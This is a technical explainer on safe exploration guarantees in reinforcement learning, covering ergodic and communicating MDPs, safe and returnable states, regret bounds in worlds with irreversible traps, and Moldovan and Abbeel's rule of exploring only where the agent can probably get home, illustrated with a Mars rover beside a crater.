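# Ergodicity, safe starting sets and the ability to return in safe exploration guarantees

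## What do ergodic, reachable and returnable mean?

Safe exploration is the problem of learning how to act in an unknown environment without causing unacceptable harm in the process. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program, or a robot that a program controls) learns from the rewards that follow its actions. The agent has to try actions to learn what they do, but it cannot recover from some of them. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gives the example of a robot helicopter learning to fly, which cannot recover on its own after a crash.

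The formal guarantees in this field depend mostly on three conditions: the agent can undo any mistake, it knows some safe places at the start, and it can always get back to a safe place. Some of the terms for these conditions come from older mathematics, where they can mean something else.

### A rover beside a crater

A rover works on a plateau on Mars, next to a crater. It can drive between neighbouring patches of the plateau in either direction, or stay where it is. It can also drive down into the crater from a patch on the rim. The crater wall is loose sand, which the rover can descend but not climb, so once it reaches the crater floor it can move around there but cannot leave.

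This is a small Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of acting over time. An MDP has states (here the patches of ground), actions (the drives available from each patch), a rule that gives the next state (possibly at random), and a reward for each step. The next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the rover got there. A policy gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

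Suppose that survey work on the plateau earns 1 point per step and the crater floor earns nothing. Over T steps, the best policy stays on the plateau and collects T points. A rover that works for 100 steps and then drives into the crater collects only 100, so its regret is T − 100. Regret is the reward an agent loses relative to a reference policy over a given number of steps. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, use an optimal policy as the reference. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, use a mentor, an outside adviser who need not be optimal. Learning theorems usually guarantee that regret grows more slowly than T, so the loss per step shrinks towards zero. The rover in the crater loses 900 points over 1,000 steps and 9,900 over 10,000, so its loss per step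 rises towards 1 point.

It matters that both sides of the comparison begin in the same state. Some papers instead compare the agent with the best policy from the agent's current state. By that measure, the rover in the crater is performing perfectly, because no policy could do better from there. Plaut and colleagues therefore reject the measure for high-stakes settings.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) calls a state a trap if reaching it forces regret to grow in proportion to the number of steps, which means the agent can never regain good performance. The crater floor is a trap, but not just because the sand keeps the rover from leaving. If the floor held a rock worth 5 points a step, driving down would be the best thing the rover could do, so the floor would not be a trap. The rover still could not get back out. The recoverability assumption in *Nonparametric General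 Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also depends on value. It compares an agent that follows the worst policy for a while and then switches to the best one with an agent that follows the best policy throughout. It does not require the first agent to be able to revisit any particular state.

A reset is an outside intervention that puts the agent and its environment back in a starting state. If a crane lifted the rover back to its landing site every 50 steps, one bad drive could lose it at most 50 steps of reward, and it could no longer be stuck in the crater for good. Simulators and video games are easy to reset, and much of the theory assumes resets by dividing time into episodes, but a rover on Mars can't be reset.

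### Two meanings of "ergodic"

In the safe exploration literature, an environment is ergodic if some policy leads from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel describe this as a world where the agent can eventually recover from any mistake. The rover's world is not ergodic because no policy leads from the crater floor to the plateau, but it would be if engineers could cut a ramp into the wall.

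Textbooks call this property "communicating". The textbook definition requires only some chance of arriving, while Moldovan and Abbeel require certainty. In a known finite MDP the two requirements are equivalent, because a rover that slips on its way up the ramp can try again from wherever it ends up. The textbook meaning of "ergodic" is much stricter, and explaining the difference requires some more terms. Under a fixed policy, the rover's movements form a Markov chain, a process in which each state determines the probabilities of the next. A state is recurrent if a rover that has been there is certain to return, and transient if it is not. A recurrent class is a group of recurrent states in which the rover can get from any state to any other but can never leave the group.

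*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) describes the classes of MDP that follow from these terms. The table applies them to the rover's world, with and without the ramp.

| Class | Condition | Crater without a ramp | Crater with a ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (textbook "ergodic") | Under every policy, all states form a single recurrent class | No | No |
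| Unichain | Every policy has one recurrent class, perhaps with some transient states | No | No |
| Communicating ("ergodic" in safe exploration) | For every pair of states, some policy leads from the first to the second | No | Yes |
| Weakly communicating | One closed group of states is communicating, and all other states are transient under every policy | No | Yes |
| Multichain, strict sense | At least one policy has two or more recurrent classes | Yes | Yes |
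| Multichain, general sense | Any finite MDP | Yes | Yes |

The first and third rows differ by one word. *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) points out that a recurrent MDP places a condition on *every* policy, whereas a communicating MDP requires only that *some* policy meet it. If a rover has even one policy that circles the plateau forever and never reaches the crater, its world is not recurrent, with or without a ramp. Safe exploration requires only that the rover be able to get home, not that every policy take it there.

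The unichain condition is almost as strict. Arora and colleagues credit Feinberg and Yang with a simple test for worlds without chance: any two loops in the map of moves must share a state. Standing still is a loop, so a world in which an agent can stand still in two different places fails the test.

The rover's world is almost weakly communicating. The crater floor meets the first half of the condition, because it is a closed group of states within which the rover can get anywhere. The plateau fails the second half, because a rover can stay there indefinitely. If the plateau were tilted so that every rover eventually slid into the crater, whatever it did, the world would be weakly communicating. The slide would be just as irreversible, but the rover could not have prevented it, so none of its choices would be a permanent mistake. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018) state in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation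 in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* that the best achievable long-run average reward in any weakly communicating MDP is the same from every starting state.

The rover's world belongs to the remaining class, multichain. Dewanto and Gallagher note that authors use the word both strictly and loosely. In the strict sense, knowing that a world is multichain tells us little about its danger, since the harmless world with the ramp is multichain too. From here on, this report uses the looser, general sense, in which some states may be unreachable from others, so some moves may be irreversible. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) uses the same ordering, in which the ergodic class lies within unichain, unichain within weakly communicating, and weakly communicating within multichain.

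A world can also fail to be communicating for a harmless reason, which is that it contains states the agent can never reach. Jaksch and colleagues measure connectedness by the diameter D, defined so that for any pair of states, some policy gets from one to the other in at most D steps on average. One unreachable state makes D infinite. Fruit and colleagues give an algorithm that copes with such states, for example an arrangement of bricks in the video game Breakout that no sequence of play can produce. But it assumes that the agent can get back to its starting state from anywhere it can go, which rules out the crater.

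(A third use of "ergodic", related to the textbook one but not the same, describes a reward process in which the average over one endless run equals the average over many parallel runs, the subject of Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*.)

Restricting an agent's actions can make part of a non-ergodic world ergodic. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes how to split a multichain MDP into pieces, each of which is communicating once the agent gives up certain actions. For the rover, that action is driving over the rim. Without it, the plateau is a communicating MDP, and the rover can explore there freely. But a learning agent does not know beforehand which action to give up.

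### Safe to be in, safe to reach, safe to leave

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) presents SafeMDP, an algorithm that visits a state only if the state meets three conditions. The state must be safe, meaning that the safety function, a numerical measure of safety, is at least a threshold h there. It must be reachable, meaning that the agent can get to it from states already certified as safe without passing through an unsafe state. It must also be returnable, meaning that the agent can get from it back to certified states through safe states only.

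A place can easily pass some of these tests and fail others. The crater floor is level, so the rover is in no danger of tipping over there, and the way down is gentle enough to drive. The floor is therefore safe and reachable, but it is not returnable. A flat-topped mesa elsewhere on the plateau has sides of the same loose sand. A rover on top could roll down and be home in minutes, but no rover can get up there, so the mesa top is safe and returnable but not reachable. A steep bank right beside the rover's usual route is reachable and returnable, since the rover can get onto it or off it in a single drive. It is not safe, because a rover standing on it may tip over, and the map of moves doesn't show that danger.

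An agent that overlooks the mesa loses some science. The other two places can end the mission, for different reasons. An agent that checks only whether places are safe to be in will drive into the crater, because the crater passes that check.

NASA's engineers faced the same distinction in 2004, when the rover Opportunity stood at the rim of Endurance Crater. "Getting into the crater is no problem," Brian Cooper, who led the rover drivers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), said in a Universe Today report. Getting out depended on the slope, the soil and how much the wheels slipped. According to JPL's *Mars Rovers Continue Unique Exploration of Mars* (2004), the slope down to the rocks of interest was about 25 degrees. The team built a test surface of rock and sand, tilted it to that angle and had a test rover climb it. Even so, NASA's Edward Weiler said there was "no guarantee of getting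 out again", and the team also weighed the science it would lose outside the crater if the rover could never leave. It was therefore considering whether the crater was a trap as well as whether it was returnable. JPL reported that when Opportunity did go in, the plan was to roll in with all six wheels and then back out to the rim, to check traction from the rover's own tracks.

### Judging a place before going there

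Opportunity's team had a test slope on Earth, but an agent exploring on its own has only the measurements it has taken so far. It can use them to judge places it has never been only if nearby places resemble one another. If safety could change arbitrarily from one patch to the next, Turchetta and colleagues note, no method could keep every visited state safe. Two tools quantify this resemblance.

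The simpler one is a Lipschitz constant L, a bound on how fast a function can change with distance. Let f(s) be the rover's safety margin at patch s: the number of degrees between the tilt there and the tilt at which the rover is in danger. The threshold h is 0. If d(s, s′) is the distance between two patches, the bound gives

f(s) ≥ f(s′) − L · d(s, s′).

Suppose the rover measures a margin of 12 degrees where it stands, and the margin changes by at most 3 degrees per metre. Then every patch within 4 metres has a margin of at least 0, which the rover can calculate without moving. If the measurement could be off by 3 degrees, the radius shrinks to 3 metres. The radius also depends on L, the assumed maximum rate of change. A cautious L of 12 degrees per metre certifies only 1 metre of ground. If L is set too low, at 1, it certifies 12 metres, and the outer 8 may hold a slope that tips the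 rover over. No finite L is correct at the edge of a sheer cliff, where the margin changes abruptly.

A Gaussian process (GP) is a statistical model of an unknown function that gives an estimate and an uncertainty at every point. The user chooses a kernel, a formula for how strongly the function's values at any two points correlate. The correlation is usually stronger between closer points, so each measurement changes the estimates and reduces the uncertainty mainly near where it was taken.

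Suppose the model initially estimates the margin at 0 degrees everywhere, with a standard deviation of 10, and the rover then takes a single exact measurement of 12 degrees. At a patch whose margin has correlation ρ with the measured one, the new estimate is 12ρ and the new standard deviation is 10√(1 − ρ²). Two metres away, where ρ might be 0.9, the estimate is 10.8 degrees with a standard deviation of about 4.4. Five metres away, where ρ might be 0.5, the estimate is 6 degrees with a standard deviation of about 8.7.

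The confidence band is the estimate plus or minus some multiple of the standard deviation. With a multiple of 2, the band at the nearer patch runs from about 2 to 19.5 degrees. All of it lies above the threshold, so the patch counts as safe. At the farther patch the band runs from about −11 to 23. The estimate there is 6 degrees, well above the threshold, but the rover has to stay away because the lower end of the band is below it. The multiple sets the failure probability δ, the allowed chance that a guarantee fails at some point in a run. With a multiple of 2, the true value at a single point falls outside the band about one time in twenty, so a guarantee that covers every patch and every step needs a larger multiple.

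SafeMDP combines the two tools by applying the Lipschitz bound from the lower end of the band at a patch it has already certified. Both tools concern only the safety function. A rover could use them to establish correctly that the crater's wall and floor never tilt more than it can stand, then drive in and be unable to get out. To rule out that drive, the rover also needs to know where its actions lead, and SafeMDP assumes that it does.

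## Why do ordinary learning guarantees fail when a mistake can be permanent?

SafeMDP is given where each action leads, but an ordinary reinforcement learner has to find out by trying actions. The usual guarantee for such a learner is that regret grows more slowly than the number of steps. A short proof shows that if even one untried action might be irreversible, no learner can have this guarantee without a further assumption.

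### Heaven or Hell

Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". At the first step, an agent chooses between two actions. One leads to Heaven, where it receives a reward of, say, 1 per step forever, and the other leads to Hell, where it receives no reward. The agent can never leave either. Action 1 leads to Heaven in world A, and action 2 leads to Heaven in world B. The agent has not yet seen anything that could distinguish the two worlds, so it picks action 1 with the same probability q in both.

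Over T steps the best policy collects T − 1 points: none for the first step and 1 for each step after it. The agent misses all of them with probability 1 − q in world A and with probability q in world B. Its expected regret is therefore

(1 − q)(T − 1) in world A, and q(T − 1) in world B.

These two losses add up to T − 1 whatever q is, so at least one of them is (T − 1)/2 or more. That is 500 points over 1,001 steps and 5,000 over 10,001 steps, so the loss per step does not shrink as the number of steps grows.

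After one step the agent knows exactly which world it is in, but that knowledge is useless. Faster computers or better statistics would not help, because the argument holds however the agent arrives at q. Prior knowledge helps only partly. If the agent knows that world A is 90% likely, it can always pick action 1, but its average regret is still 0.1(T − 1), which grows in proportion to T.

Regret also penalises an agent that refuses the gamble and keeps to what it knows. Suppose the rover from the previous section does not know whether the crater floor is worth nothing or holds the rock worth 5 points a step. Staying on the plateau for ever gives a regret of 4 points a step if the rock is there. Driving in at once gives a regret of 1 point a step if it is not. To minimise the larger of the two expected regrets, the rover should drive in with probability 4/5, which gives an expected regret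 of about 0.8T in either case. Few mission planners would accept that policy. A low worst-case regret does not imply caution, because regret counts a point the rover never found the same as a point it threw away.

To prove a positive theorem, researchers have to change the problem. Some give the agent prior knowledge or a mentor. Most, according to Plaut and colleagues, assume that the agent can recover from any error. They assume the MDP is communicating, reset the agent from time to time, or measure regret in a way that does not count the lasting effects of past errors.

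### Optimism and the way back

Algorithms for communicating worlds often explore by "optimism under uncertainty", which means treating whatever the agent has not yet tried as if it were excellent. Brafman and Tennenholtz's *R-max* (2002) is a very simple version that also appears in Moldovan and Abbeel's Mars experiments. The agent keeps a complete model of its world, in which every action in every state initially earns the highest possible reward and leads to an imaginary state where the reward is just as high. The agent finds the best plan in this model for the next T steps and follows it. Once it has tried an action in some state often enough, it replaces the optimistic entry with what it has observed and plans again.

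A plan that is best in the model is either close to the best in the world or has a fair chance of taking the agent to something it has not tried enough. The model has only so many entries to correct, so the plan can fall short only a limited number of times. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent reaches a near-optimal average reward after a number of steps that is polynomial in the size of the world, the precision required and the time the best policy needs for its average reward to get close to its long-run value.

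A rover running R-max at the rim drives into the crater because its model assigns the highest possible reward to the untried drive. The theoretical guarantee also requires the rover to repeat that drive many times. In the proof, an action counts as known only after at least (4NTRmax/ε)³ tries, where N is the number of states, T the number of steps in the plan, Rmax the highest reward and ε the permitted error. For 10 states, a 10-step plan, a highest reward of 1 and an error of 0.1, that is 64 billion tries. Nobody would use this worst-case figure in practice, but the requirement for repeated tries assumes that the rover can always return to the rim and try again.

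R-max builds on E3 ("Explicit Explore or Exploit"), an algorithm that Kearns and Singh (2002) describe in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. An E3 agent marks a state as known after enough visits. From a known state it can compute two plans, one that earns the most while staying among known states, and one that is most likely to leave them within T steps. Kearns and Singh prove that at least one of these plans is always worth following, because either the known states already allow a near-optimal return or the agent has a reasonable chance of reaching an unknown one. E3 can still make a permanent mistake, because in a state it does not yet know, the agent takes whichever action it has tried least there. A few visits to the same patch of rim are enough to send it over. Unless it knows the best achievable return in advance, the basic version also explores every state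 it can reach in reasonable time before it starts to exploit.

Both theorems cover MDPs with traps, despite the Heaven or Hell example, because they use a weaker standard. Brafman and Tennenholtz define a policy's value as what it earns from the worst starting state. In the rover's world that state is the crater floor, where every policy earns nothing, so a rover stuck there still meets its target. They defend this definition with an example much like Heaven or Hell, in which a state has one good action and every other action leads to very low value. They point out that a learner without prior knowledge cannot know the good action on its first try, and that it can learn to behave well only in states it can visit repeatedly. They add that their results are interesting mainly where every state is reachable from every other. Kearns and Singh offer the same definition for the multichain case.

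Jaksch and colleagues keep the standard and put the condition on the world instead. Their algorithm, UCRL2, maintains the set of all MDPs that are statistically plausible given the data so far. It picks the one that allows the highest average reward and follows a near-optimal policy for it. When it has used some action in some state as often as in its whole history before that policy, it starts again with a new set. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret after T steps is at most

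34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ)),

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and D the diameter, the longest average travel time between any two states under the fastest policy.

The diameter matters because an experiment may take the agent to a bad part of the world, and getting back can take up to D steps. Suppose the ramp out of the crater is slippery and each attempt to climb it succeeds with probability p. The climb takes 1/p attempts on average, which is 10 if p is 0.1 and 1,000 if p is 0.001. On bare sand p is zero, so D is infinite and the formula gives no bound.

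The bound becomes too weak to use long before that point. With 20 states, 5 actions, a failure probability of 5% and a diameter of 10, it takes about 6 billion steps to fall below T, the most the agent could lose at 1 point a step. With a diameter of 100, it takes about 700 billion. Better algorithms can't remove the problem. For any algorithm, any large enough S, A and D, and any T of at least DSA, Jaksch and colleagues construct an MDP in which the expected regret is at least 0.015√(DSAT). At T = DSA this equals 0.015T, a fixed share of the maximum possible reward. An MDP can therefore be communicating even though recovering from a mistake takes too long to be practical. If the climb takes ten million steps on average and the rover's battery lasts for one million, the rover will probably run out of power before it reaches the top.

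### States the agent cannot enter

Harmless unreachable states also make the diameter infinite, and optimistic algorithms perform badly when such states are included. The agent has never seen them, so it assigns them high rewards and some chance of being reached, and it keeps trying to reach them. Fruit and colleagues tested this on a standard taxi game in which 100 of the 500 states are combinations that can never occur. The UCRL algorithm's regret grew linearly. When they removed the impossible states, UCRL learned normally.

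The TUCRL algorithm assumes that an action cannot lead from a given state to unvisited states if, by step t, the agent has tried it there more than about √(t/SA) times without reaching a new state. This threshold rises with t, so the algorithm drops the assumption from time to time. The main term of TUCRL's regret bound grows with the square root of T and includes the diameter of only the states the agent can visit.

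In a communicating world, UCRL2's regret eventually grows only with the logarithm of T. Fruit and colleagues prove that where some states may be unreachable, no algorithm can achieve logarithmic regret without first suffering regret proportional to T for an exponentially long time. In their example, a road may or may not exist, and if it does, each attempt to take it has only a tiny probability of success. However many times the agent fails, the road could still exist with an even smaller probability of success, so an efficient learner has to keep checking.

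Fruit and colleagues say TUCRL can explore efficiently in any finite MDP, but its bound depends on their assumption that the agent can always return to its starting state, so it does not cover the crater.

### Resets

Many test problems meet that assumption because they restart after every episode. Fruit and colleagues list the taxi game, Atari games and the cart-pole balancing task among them. Kearns and Singh mention earlier work by Fiechter that gave the agent a "reset" button it could press at any time.

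Resets remove almost all the difficulty of Heaven or Hell because they in effect add a path from every state back to the start. Suppose each episode lasts 50 steps and the agent picks its first action by tossing a coin. If it picks wrongly, it loses 49 points, and from the second episode onwards it always picks correctly. Its expected regret is 24.5 points, whether it plays ten episodes or ten thousand. Over 50,000 steps without resets, the same coin toss would give it an expected regret of about 25,000 points.

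Such a bound depends on a reset that returns the agent to its starting state completely and without effort, as a simulator can. A crane can lift the rover out of the crater, but if a camera broke on the way down and is not repaired, the next episode begins in a different state from the last. Letting the agent make all its mistakes in a laboratory, where they are recoverable, is not enough either. Plaut and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent will meet new situations after it leaves the laboratory, where it cannot be reset.

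### Judging the agent from where it stands

Kearns and Singh observe that an agent can recover from its "youthful mistakes" if its score is a long-run average, because a bad start eventually stops affecting the average. It cannot if its score is discounted, because each step's reward then counts for a little less than the one before, so the early steps matter most. In the discounted case they therefore ask only that the agent soon has a near-optimal policy from the state it is in by then. Their theorem for this case holds unchanged in multichain MDPs, but the guarantee is weak because it judges the policy only from that state, which may be after the rover has fallen in.

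*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) turned this kind of standard into a general definition. Let V\*(h) be the value of the best possible policy after a history h, where value means discounted future reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let V(h) be the value of the agent's policy after the same history. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap V\*(h) − V(h) shrinks to zero in every environment of a given class as the history grows. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap's average over time shrinks to zero, so it can keep making serious errors as long as they become ever rarer.

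Both values start from the same history, including whatever the agent has done to itself, so in Hell the gap is exactly zero from the second step on. Lattimore and Hutter note this problem and remark that it seems unavoidable for learning algorithms in non-ergodic environments. In the extreme case, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) point out in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, an agent that destroys itself on its first step and receives nothing afterwards is asymptotically optimal, "but not very useful".

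Results that keep the stricter standard in very general environments still assume recoverability. *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence* attributes the difficulty of active learning to traps. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) proves that a single policy can reach the best long-run average reward in every environment in a countable class if all of them are "value-stable". Roughly, this means that the agent can regain near-optimal rewards no matter how the interaction begins.

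Asymptotic optimality is a forgiving standard, but Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in every deterministic environment that a computer program could generate, at least if a program can also compute the discounting. Such a policy would have to stop making long explorations to settle down, and in some environment one more long exploration would have led to a higher reward. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) avoid this problem with an agent called Inq, which explores at random, and more often when it expects to learn more. Inq explores with a probability that falls towards zero, but it never rules out exploring again.

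### What endless exploration does to the agent

Cohen, Catt and Hutter then asked what happens to an agent like this in a dangerous world. Their 2020 paper, *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, considers agents that are asymptotically optimal in every environment with computable probabilities. These environments need not be MDPs, and nothing resets them.

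The theorem concerns events that stay within the agent's reach. An event is "accessible infinitely often" if some recognisable situation recurs forever and some fixed course of action, begun in that situation, brings about the event with at least a fixed probability ε. The theorem also assumes "No Heaven", meaning that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach 1, the maximum. Under that assumption, if the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 every event either happens or stops being accessible. A slightly weaker result holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, covering only opportunities that recur in a positive fraction of all steps.

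If the event is the agent's own destruction, then either the agent is destroyed or at some point it loses the ability to cause that destruction, which Cohen and colleagues call being incapacitated.

The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose it takes some action in a recurring situation exactly n times and then never again. Consider a second environment that matches the true one until the agent takes that action once more, and then gives the maximum reward forever. This environment is also computable, so the agent has to be asymptotically optimal in it. But the agent never takes the action again, so its experiences are the same in both environments, and by the No Heaven assumption its value stays short of the maximum. Each time the situation recurs in the second environment, the agent could get the maximum reward from then on by taking the action. Its value there therefore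 doesn't converge to the optimal value, which contradicts the guarantee. An induction extends the argument to courses of action of any length.

If each attempt at something dangerous destroys the agent with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. At 1% per attempt, that is 37% after 100 attempts and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000. Even after surviving many attempts, the agent has to try again, because the next one might lead to Heaven.

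Without the No Heaven assumption this step would fail, since an agent that already earns nearly the maximum reward has little more to gain. Cohen and colleagues say that the three main asymptotically optimal agents in the literature, including Inq, try everything whether or not the assumption holds. They also point out that asymptotic optimality, though enough to doom the agent, is a much weaker requirement than sublinear regret.

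The theorem does not limit how long the event takes to occur, however, so an agent could do useful work for a very long time first. "Incapacitated" is also a strong word for the alternative, in which the event is no longer accessible. If engineers fenced off the crater, the rover could no longer fall in, but it could survey as well as before. Cohen and colleagues concede that the word would not suit a chess program that cannot destroy itself. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world could lose all access to its own destruction only by losing much of its power to act. That is plausible for an agent with wide powers, but it is not part of the proof.

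The proof also depends on how wide the class of environments is. The agent must allow for an environment in which the hundredth dive into a crater brings endless reward, because a program could generate such an environment. An agent that has to do well only in a narrower class, in which craters behave as expected, does not need to try the dive. Cohen and colleagues chose the wide class deliberately because they argue that the real world is not a finite, fully observable MDP.

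The theorem also does not apply to an agent that simply maximises expected reward given its beliefs, since such an agent may stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or else gives nothing forever, which has a prior probability of one half. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. One more try would then be worth at most about 0.455, compared with 0.5 for keeping to the first action, so the agent stops trying. Cohen and colleagues call this reasonable, given their theorem. A failed try in this example loses only one step's reward, but an agent that enters a crater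 might never get out. Whether it went in would depend on how likely it thought beforehand that the sand was too loose to climb.

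## Can an agent explore only where it can probably get home?

Under Moldovan and Abbeel's rule for exploring, the agent may go wherever it can learn most, as long as it could probably get home if its operators called it back. The rule doesn't depend on how much reward a place offers. It would keep the rover out of a crater with no way out even if the floor held the rock that earns 5 points a step, and both actions in Heaven or Hell would count as unsafe. An agent that follows the rule can therefore do much worse than the best policy, but the rule limits the risk of getting stuck in worlds where some moves are permanent.

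### The definition

The agent starts in a home state s₀ and follows an outbound policy πo until a recall time T, when it switches to a return policy πr. In the main version of the definition, the operators recall the agent at each step with probability 1 − γ, so γ = 0.99 gives an average outing of about 100 steps. The agent does not know exactly where its actions lead, but it has a belief β, which assigns a probability to each world it considers possible. The outbound policy is safe at level λ if there is a single return policy for which

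E_β [ E_πo [ Pr_πr (home from S_T) ] ] ≥ λ,

where S_T is the agent's state at the recall. The innermost term is the chance that the return policy brings the agent home from that state. The formula averages this chance over the states in which the recall may find the agent, and then over the possible worlds. If a helicopter learning to fly keeps to policies that are safe at level 0.99, its operators can end the experiment at a random moment with a 99% chance of a safe landing.

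Because λ is an average over possible worlds, a λ of 0.9 could mean a 10% risk of not returning in every world, or certain return in 90% of them and certain loss in the rest. If the agent's beliefs are wrong, its real chance of getting home may be far below λ.

Because safety is averaged over recall times, a plan can count as safe even if it ends somewhere the rover cannot return from. With γ = 0.99, the recall comes within 230 steps about 90% of the time, so a plan to survey the plateau for 230 steps and then drive into the crater is safe at level 0.9. Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm would not carry out this plan, because it replans after every step with a new recall time. For a rover already at the rim, driving in at once would be safe only at level 0.01.

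If the agent is sure that its world is ergodic, every policy is safe at every level and the rule has no effect.

### Three simpler rules that fail

The definition of safety has to apply to whole policies, because how safe an action is depends on how often the agent takes it. A list of safe states and actions, with the rest forbidden, can't capture this. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example in which two policies begin with the same action, which leads to a state B but carries a 20% risk. One policy then moves about harmlessly and is safe at level 0.8. The other keeps repeating an action that has a 10% chance each time of dropping the agent into a state it can never leave, so the agent is certain to end up there. Both policies use the first action and state B, so neither that action nor that state can be listed as safe or unsafe. Forbidding the repeated action would not be enough, because the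 agent could still go out, come home and go out again. At a 20% risk per outing, its chance of surviving three outings is 51%.

The definition requires a single return policy because the rover does not know which possible world it is in. A weaker rule would require only that each possible world contain some way home, even if the way differs between worlds. Suppose the rover can drive down into a basin with two exits, one leading home and the other into a pit, and it thinks each exit is equally likely to lead home. A way home certainly exists, so the weaker rule gives the trip a level of 1. But the rover has to guess which exit to take, so its chance of getting home is one half.

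The third rule would replace the many possible worlds with a single average model. Suppose an action either always works or never works, with equal probability. In the average model it works half the time, so an agent that keeps trying is sure to succeed eventually. In reality, an action that fails once will always fail. Moldovan and Abbeel construct two equally likely worlds in which a policy is unsafe, although it looks perfectly safe in the average of the two.

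### Why the exact rule is hard to apply

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that applying their definition exactly is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also solve a large class of problems with no known fast solution. Their proof uses 3SAT, a standard problem of deciding whether the variables in a formula can be set to true or false so that every clause, such as "U₁ or U₂ or not U₃", is true.

The proof turns the formula into a map. Each clause becomes a row of three squares, one for each of its terms, and the agent can leave a square only if its term is true. Each possible world is one assignment of true and false to the variables, and the agent considers them all equally likely. The outing takes the agent from home, which lies beyond the last row, to a waiting place before the first row, so it has to cross every row through a square whose term is true to get back. A return policy with any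 chance of success exists exactly when some assignment makes the whole formula true. Anyone who could quickly tell whether the outing has a level above zero could therefore also solve 3SAT quickly.

Moldovan and Abbeel's proof shows that it is hard to check whether a particular outing is safe. They state the theorem as a question about whether any safe policy exists, but on this map one does, because the agent could stay at home. The proof also concerns tiny probabilities. With 30 variables and only one assignment that works, the chance of getting home is about one in a billion, which is too low for any mission.

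Later results cover the opposite extreme, λ = 1. Van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges (2023), in *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs*, ask whether one policy is certain to reach a target in every world on a finite list. If the policy can depend only on the current state, the problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard but a proposed solution is quick to check. If the policy can also use its history, and so work out on the way which world it is in, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder still. Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, show that the answer is the same when chance picks the world from a known distribution, as in Moldovan and Abbeel's setting. They also show that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of worlds is fixed. That rarely helps an explorer,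 because even 20 unseen squares with five possible heights each give about 95 trillion possible worlds.

### Planning with a penalty for uncertainty

Moldovan and Abbeel avoid the hard problem by calculating a lower bound on the chance of getting home. They plan in the average model after all, but subtract a penalty for each action whose outcome is uncertain. Let P(s′) be the true probability that an action leads to state s′, which the agent does not know, and p(s′) its average under the agent's beliefs. The penalty for the action is

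σ = Σ E_β [ min(0, P(s′) − p(s′)) ],

where the sum runs over all states s′. It is zero if the agent knows the outcome probabilities and negative otherwise. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that, for any quantity whose expected total lies between 0 and 1 in every possible world, the average model with these penalties never gives too high a value. The chance of getting home is such a quantity.

In one of their grid worlds, for example, the agent can move east, but its way back then depends on the height of a square it hasn't seen. Four of the five possible heights leave the way open, so the true chance of return is 0.8. In the average model, however, each attempt to return succeeds with probability 0.8 regardless of earlier failures, so the agent needs 1.25 attempts on average and is certain to get home.

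The penalty corrects this. With probability 0.2 the way is blocked, and the chance of getting through is 0 instead of the average 0.8, which adds 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to the penalty. With probability 0.8 the way is open, and the chance of staying put is 0 instead of the average 0.2, which adds another 0.16. The penalty is therefore 0.32 per attempt, or 0.4 over 1.25 attempts, so the method estimates the chance of return at 0.6. The estimated risk of 0.4 is twice the true risk of 0.2. Moldovan and Abbeel report that their agent moves east only if the required level is 0.6 or less.

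The factor of two arises because the penalty uses the worst case for every outcome. An exact correction would weight each outcome by the agent's chance of getting home from it in each world. At home that chance is 1 whether or not the path was open, so the first 0.16 would disappear, leaving 0.16 × 1.25 = 0.2. But to calculate this correction, the agent would need to know its chance of getting home in every possible world, which is what made the original problem hard.

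The bound quickly becomes useless as the number of uncertain steps grows. If the way home crosses two unseen squares, each independently passable with probability 0.8, the true chance of return is 0.64 but the bound is only 0.2. With three such squares, the true chance is 0.51 and the bound falls below zero. The agent will therefore refuse many reasonably safe trips, and it can explore far only if it can see most of its way home.

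### The algorithm

At each step, the agent updates its beliefs and calculates the penalties. It then plans in two stages, which is possible because the return policy affects the rest of the problem only through the chance of getting home.

In the first stage it looks for the best return policy in the average model, with a reward of 1 for reaching home and a penalty for each uncertain action on the way. This gives a value v(s) for every state s, which is a lower bound on the chance of getting home from there. In the second stage it looks for the outbound policy that learns the most, subject to the constraint that, on average in the same model,

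Σ γᵗ [ (1 − γ) v(S_t) + γ σ(S_t, A_t) ] ≥ λ,

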